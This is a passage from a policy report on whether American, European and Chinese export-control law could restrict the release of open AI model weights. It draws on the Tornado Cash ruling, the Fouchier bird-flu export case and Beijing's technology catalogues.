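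IEEPA covers property in which a foreigner has an interest, and it is unclear whether that includes weights already on Americans' computers. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court rejected sanctions on some of the programs behind Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of cryptocurrency. The court held that those programs were not property because nobody could alter them or stop others from using them. Developers can't recall published weights either. But Moonshot AI attached a licence to Kimi K3 and could try to enforce it, which gives the government a better argument that the company kept an interest in the weights.

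### The bird flu papers and European law

The European Union's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, covers items with both civilian and military uses. Its controls on technology exempt information "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research", which sound much like the American exemptions. The regulation defines basic scientific research as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, and not primarily for a practical purpose. This is narrower than the American definition, which depends on whether researchers can publish the work, not on why they did it.

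In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets. He wanted to publish the work in *Science*, an American journal. The Dutch government told him he needed an export licence even to send the manuscript, because the virus was on the control list. Fouchier objected but applied. The government granted the licence in April 2012, and the paper came out in June.

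Erasmus still wanted a court to rule that the paper had never needed a licence. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem sided with the government. It found that the work was not basic research, because it had the practical aim of learning whether the virus could become a pandemic threat. It also found that the paper was not in the public domain, because it contained information missing from earlier publications. In 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set the judgment aside on procedural grounds without deciding whether the paper had needed a licence.

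On the Haarlem court's reading, a scientist cannot avoid the licence requirement by publishing controlled information, because it is not public until it is published. The American rule expressly exempts a manuscript being sent to a foreign journal. An American in Fouchier's position could therefore have sent the paper without an export licence, unless the government had classified the work.

The European regulation also counts making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU as an export, which includes uploading it to a public website. If the EU added powerful weights to its control list, the French company Mistral might need a licence before each covered release. It could also need one for its technical reports if the new entry covered methods as well as weights. The exemption for basic research would offer little protection, because training papers describe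 work aimed at building a better product.

The EU's dual-use control list had no entry for model weights as of its 2025 update, so European developers could ordinarily publish them without a dual-use licence. Governments can still require a licence for an unlisted item when they suspect certain military uses or a link to weapons of mass destruction. This power resembles the American "is informed" letter and is better suited to a shipment to a known customer than to a public release.

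### What Beijing could do

The Chinese government could stop releases that American law cannot stop. It keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. In August 2020 it added some AI methods, including technology for personalised recommendations, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm. The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, separately covers dual-use items and related technical data.

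Officials could add model weights to either list. They would have to make clear that giving the weights away counts as an export, because the catalogue's rules were written mainly for trade, investment and technical cooperation. An October 2025 rule on rare-earth technology shows how they might do it. It exempted public-domain technology and basic research but set penalties for making controlled technology public without permission. A similar rule on AI would stop developers from avoiding the need for a licence by publishing first. Beijing suspended the rare-earth rule a month later as part of a trade truce with Washington.

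Beijing may not need a formal rule to stop Chinese companies from releasing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that the government can certainly do so, "whether through legal or other means". He infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Besides the commercial benefits that Sharma describes, cheap open models let Beijing challenge American companies' prices.

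Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this. The most capable models can need hardware worth millions of dollars, and anyone using one to organise a revolt would still have to communicate through platforms the state monitors. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger. If he is right, Washington and Beijing could come to fear the same models, which would make MacCarthy's proposal for cooperation more realistic.

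In a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source, but also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and security. The next few model releases may force a decision, especially if a Chinese model proves able to break into Chinese networks.
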